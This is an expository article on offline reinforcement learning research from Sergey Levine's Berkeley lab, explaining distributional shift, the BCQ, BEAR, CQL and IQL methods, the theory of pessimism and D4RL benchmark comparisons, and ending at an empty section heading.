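# Sergey Levine's lab at Berkeley and offline reinforcement learning

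## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why ordinary methods fail

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting, seeing what reward follows, and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program still aims to earn as much reward as possible, but it must learn only from a fixed set of recorded experience, without acting to collect more. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

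The Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on offline reinforcement learning since 2019, often with colleagues at Google. Sergey Levine, who heads the lab, finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2014 and joined the Berkeley faculty in fall 2016, according to his L4DC conference biography. The lab argued that offline learning is hard mainly because of distributional shift, the gap between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy would produce. It proposed conservatism, which means deliberately keeping value estimates low, or the policy close to the data, where the data offers little evidence.

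In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from Berkeley and Google, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain why learning from a fixed dataset would be useful. Image classifiers and speech recognisers improved as people trained them on larger stored datasets. Reinforcement learning mostly did not benefit in this way, because the usual algorithm gathers new experience every time it learns a new policy. That is expensive in robotics, and in driving or medicine it can injure someone. No hospital would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have long records of what doctors did and what happened next. Robots can practise, but in Imbue's podcast interview *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*, Levine guessed that a robot left to learn in a home would flail at first, break a window and the dishes, and eventually break itself. Even where practice is safe, a cooking robot would need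 new data from many kitchens for every new dish. With offline learning, it could reuse all the data it had recorded, and perhaps work out how to make a soup with onions and carrots from one soup with onions and another with carrots.

### States, rewards and the Bellman backup

At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. For a grasping robot, the state might be a camera image, the action a movement of the arm, and the reward 1 if the gripper comes up holding something and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the dataset, such as a program or a group of doctors or drivers with different habits.

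Later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so the quantity to maximise is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Most of the methods that matter here learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Given an accurate Q-function the policy is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest value. To train one, the algorithm picks a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

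r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. This update is the Bellman backup. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, and for that reason people call the procedure bootstrapping. Actor-critic methods, the usual choice when actions are continuous, train a separate policy network to find actions with high Q-values and put its choice where the maximum stands. For present purposes the difference hardly matters.

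The target doesn't depend on how the action a was chosen, so in principle Q-learning should work offline unchanged, by loading the old data and never adding to it. Researchers had been doing that for years. In his 2021 lecture slides, which share the title *Offline Reinforcement Learning* with the tutorial, Levine credits two 2005 papers for this approach, one by Ernst and colleagues using decision trees and one by Riedmiller using neural networks.

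Q-learning can work rather well on a fixed dataset. The slides include results for QT-Opt, a robot-grasping system that Google researchers and Levine built on Q-learning. Trained only on 580,000 stored grasps, it succeeded 87% of the time. After another 28,000 grasps collected live, it succeeded 96% of the time. The live grasps added less than 5% to the data but eliminated about two thirds of the failures, which suggests that fresh data helps in a way that more old data would not.

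### Questions about actions nobody took

A policy has to act differently from the behavior recorded in its dataset to improve on it. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the doctor had prescribed the other drug. Ordinary supervised learning avoids such questions because it assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, whereas offline reinforcement learning aims to leave that distribution. Tucker and Levine (2020), in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a maze. If nobody in the data ever took a certain turn, there is no way to tell from the data whether it leads to the goal.

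The tutorial uses a result on imitation from Ross and colleagues (2011) to show how much damage this can do. Suppose the dataset gives the best possible action for every state, which no real log does, and a policy is trained on it by behavioural cloning, meaning supervised learning that predicts the recorded action from the state. If the policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, and the task has a horizon of H decisions from start to end, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes is C + H²ε, where C is a constant. If the learner can instead run its own policy, and somebody labels the right action in the states it reaches, the bound falls to C + Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring C, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second is 1.

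The square appears because the policy may never recover. One slip takes it into a state unlike any in the data, where the 1% error rate no longer holds, and it may keep erring until the task ends. There are H chances to slip, and each can lead to up to H mistakes. This worst-case bound is loose. A policy that slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and errs at every step from then on, would average about 37 mistakes in 100 decisions, compared with 1 if its error rate stayed at 1%.

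Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this example is somewhat outside their main subject, since it concerns cloning and ignores rewards. But they cite a lower bound by Kidambi and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, no offline reinforcement learning method can avoid quadratic growth with the horizon.

No algorithm can find a rewarding region that the data never touches, so the tutorial assumes that the data covers the good regions well enough. In a footnote, Levine and his coauthors admit that they knew of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy from any offline algorithm. In 2020, someone with a million hospital records therefore had no general way to test whether those records were sufficient.

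### How the error gets into the values

Distributional shift causes problems both during training and when the policy is running. Unfamiliar states matter only once the policy is running, as in the imitation example, because training evaluates the Q-function only in states from the dataset. Unseen actions, those that the dataset does not contain for a given state, cause problems during training because the target in the Bellman backup takes a maximum over all actions, including unseen ones.

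Suppose every action in the next state is truly worth 10. The network estimates the recorded actions correctly, but for one action that nobody took it has to extrapolate, and it estimates 15. The maximum is then 15, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the previous state is r + 14.85 instead of r + 9.9, which is 4.95 too high. If the network had estimated 5, the target would have been correct, because the maximum would still have been 10. The errors therefore don't average out, since the backup keeps overestimates and drops underestimates.

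The inflated value then enters the target for the state before that one, and the error keeps passing back to earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues call this bootstrapping error in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019). They show that the total error after each round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the worst error from the round before. If every round adds an error of size δ, the total can climb to δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. For unseen actions, δ itself can be large because training never corrects the network's output there.

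A learner that can still act needs no special method to correct an overestimate. It tries the action it values at 15, receives 10, and lowers its estimate. Overestimation can even be useful then, because it leads the learner to explore. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error remains.

A group in Montreal had described the problem first, under the name extrapolation error. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained an actor-critic method called DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of data: everything another DDPG learner had experienced over a million noisy steps, a million steps from a trained expert, and a live feed of another learner's experience. In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that collected the data. The live feed is the most telling case,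 because both learners ran the same algorithm on the same data at the same time, and differed only in that one of them had chosen the actions. The other did much worse in every trial.

Their remedy was batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns what actions the data contains in each state and generates a handful of similar ones. A second network can adjust each of these slightly, and BCQ then chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The method is close to behavioural cloning with one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the size of the adjustments become unlimited. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simple tabular version, in an environment without randomness, does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data, provided the data consists of connected trajectories. In their experiments,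 BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task. A follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that existing methods also fell short of the behaviour policy when actions were discrete, and that a discrete version of BCQ outperformed them.

### BEAR

The Berkeley lab's first answer was BEAR, short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction. To demonstrate the failure, Kumar and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic, a strong standard method, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The trained policies earned negative returns, while their Q-values grew so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale.

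Performance gets worse as training goes on, but overfitting doesn't seem to be the cause. More data should reduce overfitting, and increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 samples did not fix the problem. In his slides, Levine also rejects bad data as the explanation, because simply cloning the best of the data usually does better, so the data contained useful information that the algorithm was losing.

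Another of the paper's experiments seems like better evidence for the diagnosis. When a policy that acts uniformly at random has collected the data, every action is about equally common and there are hardly any unseen ones. If unseen actions cause the trouble, an unmodified algorithm should cope. It did: ordinary actor-critic learning often performed well on random data and failed on expert data, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the quality of the data were what mattered. (Random data also contains mistakes to learn from, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause.)

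The remedy is to limit which policies the backup may consider. Call the permitted set Π. Kumar and colleagues prove that the long-run gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C(Π) × E + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α(Π) ].

E is the error left after fitting the Q-function, averaged over the states in the data and taken for the worst permitted policy. C(Π) measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data. It equals 1, its minimum, when a single policy collected the data and Π contains only that policy, and it can be infinite when permitted policies reach places the data doesn't cover. α(Π) measures how much is lost because the best policy may lie outside Π. Enlarging Π raises C and lowers α, so a designer has to trade one against the other. The bound is useful for showing this trade-off, but it is of little use as a numerical guarantee,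 since the factor in front is 9,900 when γ = 0.99.

BCQ and several related methods keep the learned policy's probability distribution close to that of the behaviour policy, so actions that were common in the data stay common. Kumar and colleagues thought this too strict. They allow any policy that avoids actions whose probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold, however often it chooses each of the others. This constrains only the distribution's support, meaning the set of actions that have a real chance of occurring. If the data came from random actions, a distribution constraint would force the learned policy to stay fairly random, whereas a support constraint would let it take the best action every time.

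Kumar's (2019) Berkeley blog post about the method, *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, gives an example in which the difference is drastic. An agent on a line has to walk to a goal, and the behaviour policy steps the wrong way 90% of the time in every state between the start and the goal, though both directions appear in the data. A policy that must resemble this behaviour almost never arrives, and its chances shrink towards zero as the line gets longer. Relaxing the penalty doesn't help, because some states on the far side of the start have unseen actions, and a weak penalty lets the inflated values of those actions spread back along the line. The support constraint provides the strict rule those states need and the lax rule the others need, so the agent reaches the goal with certainty. The example was built to make the point, and Kumar notes that the designers of several rival methods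 argued that matching the distribution might be enough in practice.

Implementing the idea is harder than stating it, since nobody knows the exact support of a doctor's or a robot's past behaviour in a continuous space of actions. BEAR uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. Take some actions from the data and some from the learned policy, and score the similarity of any two actions with a kernel, a function that is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. Training then goes as follows:

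1. Draw a batch of recorded steps. In each next state, sample several actions from the current policy and use the best-valued one to compute the target.
2. Fit several Q-functions to that target.
3. Update the policy to choose actions that score well under the minimum of the Q-functions, while holding its average MMD from the data below 0.05.

With plenty of samples, MMD compares whole distributions, which is the constraint Kumar and colleagues wanted to avoid, so they use very few. Four or five actions from each distribution are too few to compare frequencies, but an action far from everything in the data still stands out. Their simulations support this, and they found 4 samples slightly better than 10. They have no proof that the approach works in high-dimensional action spaces, and they list a sounder method as future work.

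Taking the minimum over several Q-functions is a second precaution. If the networks disagree about an action, the policy has to rely on the lowest estimate. This precaution seems to matter less, since averaging the Q-functions worked about as well in the reported experiments, and better on Walker2d, a simulated walking task.

They tested BEAR on simulated robots with a million recorded steps per dataset and five random seeds. The results depend a good deal on who collected the data:

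- On mediocre data, from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat both BCQ and an unmodified actor-critic method by wide margins. BCQ often did about as well as plain cloning, which suggests that it was mostly copying.
- On random data BEAR did much better than the policy behind the data, and BCQ did poorly. The unmodified method was also strong here, and in the results that Kumar shows it was the best of all.
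- On expert data BEAR matched the expert. So, more or less, did BCQ and cloning, while the unmodified method failed.

BEAR worked on all three kinds of data and clearly outperformed the alternatives on mediocre data, which most real logs probably resemble, though it was not the best choice everywhere. Replacing its MMD penalty with a more standard distribution constraint, the KL divergence, gave worse results on Hopper and Walker2d even after careful tuning. On HalfCheetah the KL version sometimes learned faster, so the evidence for constraining support is good but not uniform across tasks.

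Kumar and colleagues report that BEAR's performance could still decay over long training runs, and there is no obvious way to notice this offline, because the only sure test of a policy is to run it. BEAR also compares its policy's actions with others that, in practice, it draws from a model fitted to the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues count reliance on such a model among the main weaknesses of policy constraints. If half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simple bell-shaped model of their steering is centred on driving straight into it, and the constraint then allows an action that nobody took. Conservative Q-Learning, which the lab published in 2020, lowers the value estimates themselves and doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy.

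## Conservative Q-Learning and Implicit Q-Learning

After BEAR, the Berkeley lab developed two main ways to address the inflated values of unseen actions. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL, 2020) lowers those values, while Implicit Q-Learning (IQL, 2021) trains its Q-function without using them.

### The CQL loss

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual training loss. The Q-function is trained to minimise

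α × [average Q under the learned policy − average Q under the data] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

The squared part is the Bellman error, the gap between the current estimate and the target from the Bellman backup. Both averages in the square brackets use states from the dataset. One uses the actions the learned policy would choose in those states, so minimising the loss lowers their values. The other uses the recorded actions and has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises their values. The number α sets the weight of these two terms relative to the Bellman error.

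If the network overestimates the value of an unseen action, the policy starts to choose it. The action then counts toward the average estimated value of the policy's actions but not toward the average for actions in the data, so training lowers its value until the policy stops choosing it.

Suppose that in some state "left" and "right" each make up half of the data, the learned policy goes left 80% of the time, and α is 1. Suppose also that this is the last step of the task, so the target is just the reward. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

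learned value = target − α × (policy's probability / data's probability − 1).

For left the shift is −(0.8/0.5 − 1) = −0.6, and for right it is −(0.2/0.5 − 1) = +0.6. CQL therefore overestimates the value of going right. But the policy mostly goes left, so its expected value changes by 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.36. The bound holds for the policy's expected value but not for every action, because the loss raises the value of any action that the policy takes less often than it appears in the data.

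The policy's value falls by α times the sum, over actions, of (policy's probability − data's probability)² / data's probability. This sum is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The reductions accumulate through the backup at earlier steps, so a reduction of 0.36 in every state adds up to 36 when γ is 0.99.

Kumar and colleagues also consider a simpler loss without the data average. This loss gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but a much looser one. In the example, it would lower left by 1.6 and right by 0.4, and the policy's value would fall by 1.36 instead of 0.36. For the loss with the data average, they prove that the bound would fail for some policies if the actions whose values it raises came from any distribution other than the data's.

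In practice the policy keeps changing during training, so Kumar and colleagues replace its average with one for a policy that strongly prefers whatever the Q-function currently rates highly. The bracket becomes

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q under the data,

where the sum runs over all actions. This log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. With two recorded actions valued at 10 and an unseen one wrongly valued at 15, it comes to about 15.01, and almost 99% of the downward push falls on the unseen action. When actions are continuous, the algorithm has to estimate the sum from samples, which becomes noisy if there are many dimensions, as with a robot hand that has 24 joints. For such cases they offer a variant that weights actions by the previous policy. The whole change takes about 20 lines of code on top of a standard method.

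### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs assume that every action has a nonzero probability of appearing in every state in the dataset. This is an odd assumption for a method meant to deal with unseen actions, and Kumar and colleagues say they make it for simplicity. Without it, the formula above divides by zero. The Bellman error doesn't constrain the value of an action that never appears, so in a plain table of values the simple penalty would lower that value without limit. The log-sum-exp form is gentler because it pushes an action's value down less as that value falls below the others.

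α also has to be large enough to outweigh sampling error, since a handful of lucky rewards can make a policy look better than it is. The required α shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state, so four times the data allows half the α. It also grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. The two averages then cancel, and CQL has no penalty left to offset a lucky sample.

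Another result guarantees safe policy improvement, meaning that with high probability the learned policy earns at least as much as the behaviour policy minus a margin ζ. This margin is a sampling-error term minus the policy's improvement in a model of the environment built directly from the data. With plenty of data ζ can be negative, which guarantees a real improvement, but with little data it can be so large that the guarantee is empty. This is partly because the sampling-error term contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. "Safe" here refers only to the reward the theorem is given, so if a hospital's recorded reward leaves out a side effect, a policy that causes more of it can still count as a safe improvement.

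The proofs cover tables of values, linear functions and a simplified account of neural networks. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work, so whether the bound holds in practice has to be tested. They tested it on three Hopper datasets by subtracting each policy's actual return from the return its Q-function predicted. A negative difference means the prediction was a lower bound.

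| Source of the Hopper data | CQL | CQL without the data average | Minimum of 20 Q-functions | BEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Everything from a training run | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |

CQL's predictions were below the true return on all three datasets, and the data average made its bound much tighter, as the theory predicts. Taking the minimum of 20 Q-functions failed badly. BEAR's prediction was slightly more accurate than CQL's on the partly trained policy's data, though too optimistic, and was wildly wrong only on the training-run data. All three datasets involve the same robot, so this is fairly narrow evidence for a general claim.

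Kumar and colleagues also compared the learned values of recorded actions with the highest value among randomly drawn ones. The recorded actions generally had higher values under CQL, but lower values under BEAR. On expert data, BEAR's gap grew during training until the policy's performance collapsed. Constraining the policy can keep it away from overvalued actions for a while, but it does not correct the value estimates.

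### The charge of excessive conservatism

CQL's lower bound can be too low to be useful. Its penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, so it can greatly reduce the estimated values of rare good actions. If an action makes up 1% of the data and the policy would take it 80% of the time, its value shifts by −79 when α is 1. In a log that mixes a few experts with many novices, the rare action may be the one worth learning.

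Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by mixing expert data with random data for two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They kept each dataset at a million samples and raised the random share from 50% to 90%. CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. This alone doesn't prove much, since there was also less expert data to learn from. But their own method declined much more slowly on the same datasets, which suggests that the expert data still contained more than CQL managed to use. (On Hopper the two methods did about equally well until the random share reached 90%.)

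Their method multiplies the data average in CQL's loss by 1 + δ, which raises the learned values. When δ was too low, the method stayed very conservative and did poorly, but when it was too high, the Q-values grew towards infinity and the return fell towards zero, so some pessimism was clearly necessary. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from reducing pessimism, because the method also groups similar samples and gives rare groups more weight, and because in a table of exact values a constant δ would raise every action's value equally, without changing which action looks best.

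Kim and Oh (2026) make the same complaint in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describing CQL's performance as highly sensitive to α. They note that several successors reduce its pessimism by adding components, such as extra networks or a model of the behaviour policy, which bring their own tuning problems. Their method keeps CQL's penalty but computes targets from longer stretches of recorded trajectories. The Q-function then estimates the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with weight λ and the learned policy with weight 1 − λ. With λ at one half, the mixture in the left-right example goes left 65% of the time, and its value falls by 0.18 instead of 0.36. The bound is tighter because it applies to a policy closer to the data, so a large λ also limits how far the result can improve on the data.

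### The theory of pessimism

Pessimism has a good theoretical justification that doesn't depend on neural networks or unseen actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain it with a bandit, a problem with a single decision and no later states. Suppose one action has an expected reward of 1 and was tried 10,000 times in the logged data, while a hundred others have an expected reward of 0 and were tried once each. If rewards have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest reward among the hundred will typically be about 2.5. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will almost certainly pick one of the hundred, because a single try is too little data to average out the noise.

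Subtracting a penalty that reflects each estimate's uncertainty fixes this. With a penalty of 4 divided by the square root of the number of tries, the good action scores about 0.96, while an action with one try would need an observed reward of almost 5 to beat it. Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps. They prove that if the penalties are, with high probability, at least as large as the estimation errors, the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The bound therefore doesn't depend on how well the data cover bad actions. For linear problems, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, they also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case except by factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

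This partly fills a gap that Levine and colleagues had admitted in their tutorial, which gave no useful condition for a dataset to be good enough. At least for linear problems, a dataset is good enough if it covers the best policy's path. But a hospital could not check this from its own records without already knowing what the best policy would do.

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, from other Berkeley groups, study how the same kind of pessimism performs on data ranging from pure expert demonstrations to broad exploration. With N samples, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in general but to 1/N when the data is almost all expert, and the algorithm doesn't need to be told which case applies. The exception is a plain bandit where the best action makes up more than half the data. There, choosing the most common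 action has an error that shrinks exponentially with N, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal both there and on broader data unless it is told in advance which kind of data it has.

These results support pessimism in general more than CQL in particular. The penalty in the theory shrinks as evidence accumulates, but CQL's penalty depends on the ratio between the policy's and the data's action probabilities. With α fixed, CQL therefore lowers the estimated value of going left in the earlier example by 0.6 whether the log contains ten samples or ten million.

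The case for pessimism also assumes that the policy stops learning once it is running. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. In their bandit example, one arm gives a reward half the time and the data contains nothing about the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent pulls the known arm for all 100 rounds. Their agent considers many possible rewards for the unknown arm, tries it briefly, and keeps whichever arm turns out better. This loses a little reward if the unknown arm is worse but gains a lot if it is better. A full version of the method performed about as well as leading conservative methods on standard benchmarks. That seems like a strong objection to pessimism as a universal rule, but the objection is weaker where one bad trial can injure a patient.

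### Implicit Q-Learning

The easiest way to avoid unseen actions is to use the recorded next action in the target instead of the best one. The Q-function then estimates how well the behaviour policy does, which is safe but leaves little room for improvement. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) changes the squared error to estimate the value of the best recorded action without taking a maximum over actions that might be unseen.

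Ordinary squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the best guess is the average. The expectile loss multiplies the squared error by τ when the guess is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, the best guess m, called the expectile, satisfies τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, which gives m = 10τ. The expectile is 5 at τ = 0.5, 7 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9. As τ rises from 0.5, the estimate moves from the average value of the recorded actions towards the value of the best one.

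Applying this loss directly to the Bellman targets would reward luck. Imagine an action that leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal chance, and another that always leads to a state worth 6. Ignoring discounting, the gamble is worth 5. But an expectile at τ = 0.9 would value it at 9, and the learner would prefer it to the sure 6. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore train a separate state-value function V(s) alongside the Q-function:

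1. Fit V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions, using the expectile loss. This is optimistic about which action to take.
2. Fit Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′), using ordinary squared error. This averages over what happens after the action.

The gamble now gets a Q-value of 5 and the sure option gets 6. Neither step evaluates an action outside the dataset.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the best value achievable using only actions with nonzero probability in the data. In the limit, IQL therefore satisfies the support constraint that BEAR could only approximate. The result assumes exact expectiles and no error from the network. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes similar idealised assumptions and notes that they are common in analyses of IQL.

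With τ below 1, the expectile still depends on how often an action appears in the data. If the action worth 10 makes up only 1% of the data, the expectile is about 0.8 at τ = 0.9 and only 5 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for simulated mazes and 0.7 for running and walking robots, because a higher τ makes the fitting harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, which has to be balanced against noise in finite samples. In continuous environments, an exact state rarely occurs twice, so the network has to infer the range of available actions from similar states.

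In a small maze test, the dataset contained one ideal route and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random place. One method evaluated the behaviour policy and then improved on it only once. Its values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values because it repeats the backup, which carries the value of good actions back from state to state.

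### Policy extraction and the return of the constraint

IQL's value training produces no policy, so a separate step has to extract one. Kostrikov and colleagues use advantage-weighted regression, a form of behavioural cloning in which better actions count for more. Each recorded action gets the weight

exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))),

and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions under these weights. The difference Q − V is the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the value assigned to the state. When β is 0 this is plain cloning, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest Q-values. They cap the weights at 100 so that a few samples can't dominate.

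This is where a constraint to the data comes back in. A policy flexible enough to fit the weighted data perfectly would choose each action in proportion to its frequency in the data times its weight. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the data and is worth 1 more than the alternative. The policy would take it about 1.6% of the time with β = 0.5, and about 17% of the time with β = 3, both values that Kostrikov and colleagues used in experiments. They acknowledge that this step imposes an implicit constraint. (They also take the lower of two Q-functions when training V and the policy, which adds some ordinary pessimism.)

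IQL learns its values without using the policy, so a poor policy cannot corrupt them. Training is also quick, with a million updates taking about 20 minutes, against 80 for the same team's fast version of CQL. But the finished policy can still take unseen actions, even though training avoids them. Kostrikov and colleagues use a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and its centre can fall on an action that nobody took, as in the example of the drivers and the obstacle.

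## The D4RL benchmark and the case for imitation

IQL ends with a weighted form of behavioural cloning, which raises the question of whether the value learning before it is worth the extra effort. Most of the evidence on this question comes from D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that the Berkeley lab and colleagues at Google released in 2020.

### What D4RL tests

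Researchers had mostly tested offline methods on data that ordinary reinforcement learning agents produced during training. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, object that real records are messier. People and hand-written programs produce them, often while doing something other than the task at hand. Their benchmark has 42 datasets, typically of about a million steps each, in seven simulated domains:

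- **Locomotion.** Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have to run forward. The data comes from a random policy, a partly trained one ("medium"), everything a learner experienced on the way to that level ("medium-replay"), or a half-and-half mixture that includes an expert ("medium-expert").
- **Maze2D.** A ball has to reach a goal in a maze. In the data, a scripted planner steers it to one random place after another.
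- **AntMaze.** A four-legged robot replaces the ball.
- **Adroit.** A robot hand with 24 joints hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Each task has 25 human demonstrations, a larger set that adds attempts by a policy cloned from them, and a set from an expert policy.
- **FrankaKitchen.** A robot arm operates a microwave, a kettle and cupboards. The data comes from people, who were often doing other chores than the ones in the test.
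- **Flow.** The policy controls cars in simulated traffic, and the data comes from a hand-designed model of human driving or from random accelerations.
- **CARLA.** The policy drives a simulated car using camera images, and scripted drivers supply the data.

Fu and colleagues chose simulators because the reliable way to judge a policy is to run it. They mention a 2017 contest on placing advertisements, in which judges had to estimate each policy's performance from logs. Even with an enormous dataset, the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. But because it relies on simulation, D4RL has little of the randomness found in medicine or finance.

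To compare tasks, they convert each policy's return to a normalised score:

100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

On HalfCheetah, for example, the expert earns about 12,100, and a policy that earns 5,200 scores 44. In AntMaze the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

D4RL also asks researchers to tune on some tasks and report final results on others, because earlier researchers had chosen their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which nobody can do in a truly offline problem. For example, researchers may tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but should then report results on Hopper and a fourth robot, Ant. Most don't seem to have followed this rule. Kostrikov and colleagues include HalfCheetah and Walker2d in IQL's headline results, and so do most of the papers they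 compare it with.

AntMaze is the main test of stitching, which means joining pieces of different recorded trajectories into a better one. If one trajectory goes from A to B and another from B to C, a learner that can stitch will get from A to C, even though no recorded trajectory does. In the medium and large mazes, the planner sent the robot to random or hand-picked places, so few or no trajectories run from the test's start to its goal. But Fu and colleagues checked that the robot had walked each corridor several times, so the data contains the pieces of a route.

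### The case for imitation

Most of the trouble in offline learning comes from bootstrapping with unseen actions, which supervised learning avoids. If a dataset already contains good behaviour, it may be enough to find that behaviour and copy it. The simplest way is to rank the trajectories by return and clone only the best 10%, which uses rewards to select data without learning a value function.

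In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) go further and train a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on whole trajectories. For each step, the network receives the reward still to come, the state and the action. It learns to predict the action from the other two and the earlier steps. To use it, one asks for a high return, say 100. If the first action earns 3, the next request is for 97, and so on.

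Decision Transformer does not estimate the value of actions, so it cannot overestimate that value. Chen and colleagues also argue that a transformer can connect an action directly with a reward many steps later, while the Bellman backup passes that reward back slowly. In a small example, the method did more than copy whole trajectories. It was trained only on random walks through a graph, but it found the shortest paths when given the highest return available at each point as its target.

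Other methods keep some value learning but simplify it. One-step methods use only recorded actions to estimate the value of the behaviour policy, then improve on that policy once. TD3+BC adds a cloning term to TD3, a standard actor-critic method, so that the policy stays near the recorded actions. It still repeats the Bellman backup, so its success would support simple constraints more than imitation.

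If these methods score as well as CQL and IQL, repeated value learning may not be worthwhile. Kostrikov and colleagues compared them in 2021, reporting totals out of roughly 900 for nine locomotion datasets and 600 for six AntMaze datasets. The last column here includes only the four medium and large maze datasets, out of 400.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Medium and large mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
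| Cloning, all data | 467 | 100 | 0 |
| Cloning, best 10% | 666 | 134 | 21 |
| Decision Transformer | 673 | 112 | 0 |
| One-step method | 685 | 125 | 0 |
| TD3+BC | 677 | 164 | 14 |
| CQL | 699 | 304 | 146 |
| IQL | 692 | 378 | 228 |

The case for imitation is nearly right on locomotion. Cloning the best 10% of the data comes within 33 points of CQL in total, or less than four points per dataset, and closes 86% of the gap between plain cloning and CQL. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the locomotion data contains many near-optimal trajectories. This is clearest in the medium-expert datasets, where half of the data comes from an expert and cloning the best 10% scores between 93 and 111.

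The larger mazes have hardly any good trajectories to copy, and the imitation methods almost always fail there. On the small U-shaped maze, where copying can work, TD3+BC and IQL each score a total of 150 out of 200, so IQL's whole advantage over TD3+BC on AntMaze comes from the mazes that need stitching.

Repeating the backup isn't sufficient, though, because TD3+BC does that too and totals only 14 on the larger mazes. Better evidence comes from varying a single setting within IQL. Raising τ, which makes its value estimates more optimistic, was crucial for good AntMaze scores. Stitching has remained a standard objection to Decision Transformer, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it "the central limitation" and covers variants designed to deal with it. (Decision Transformer is also slow to train. Kostrikov and colleagues needed 16 hours for it, far longer than for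 IQL, though they ran its original code instead of rewriting it for speed.)

### How much the scores depend on who ran them

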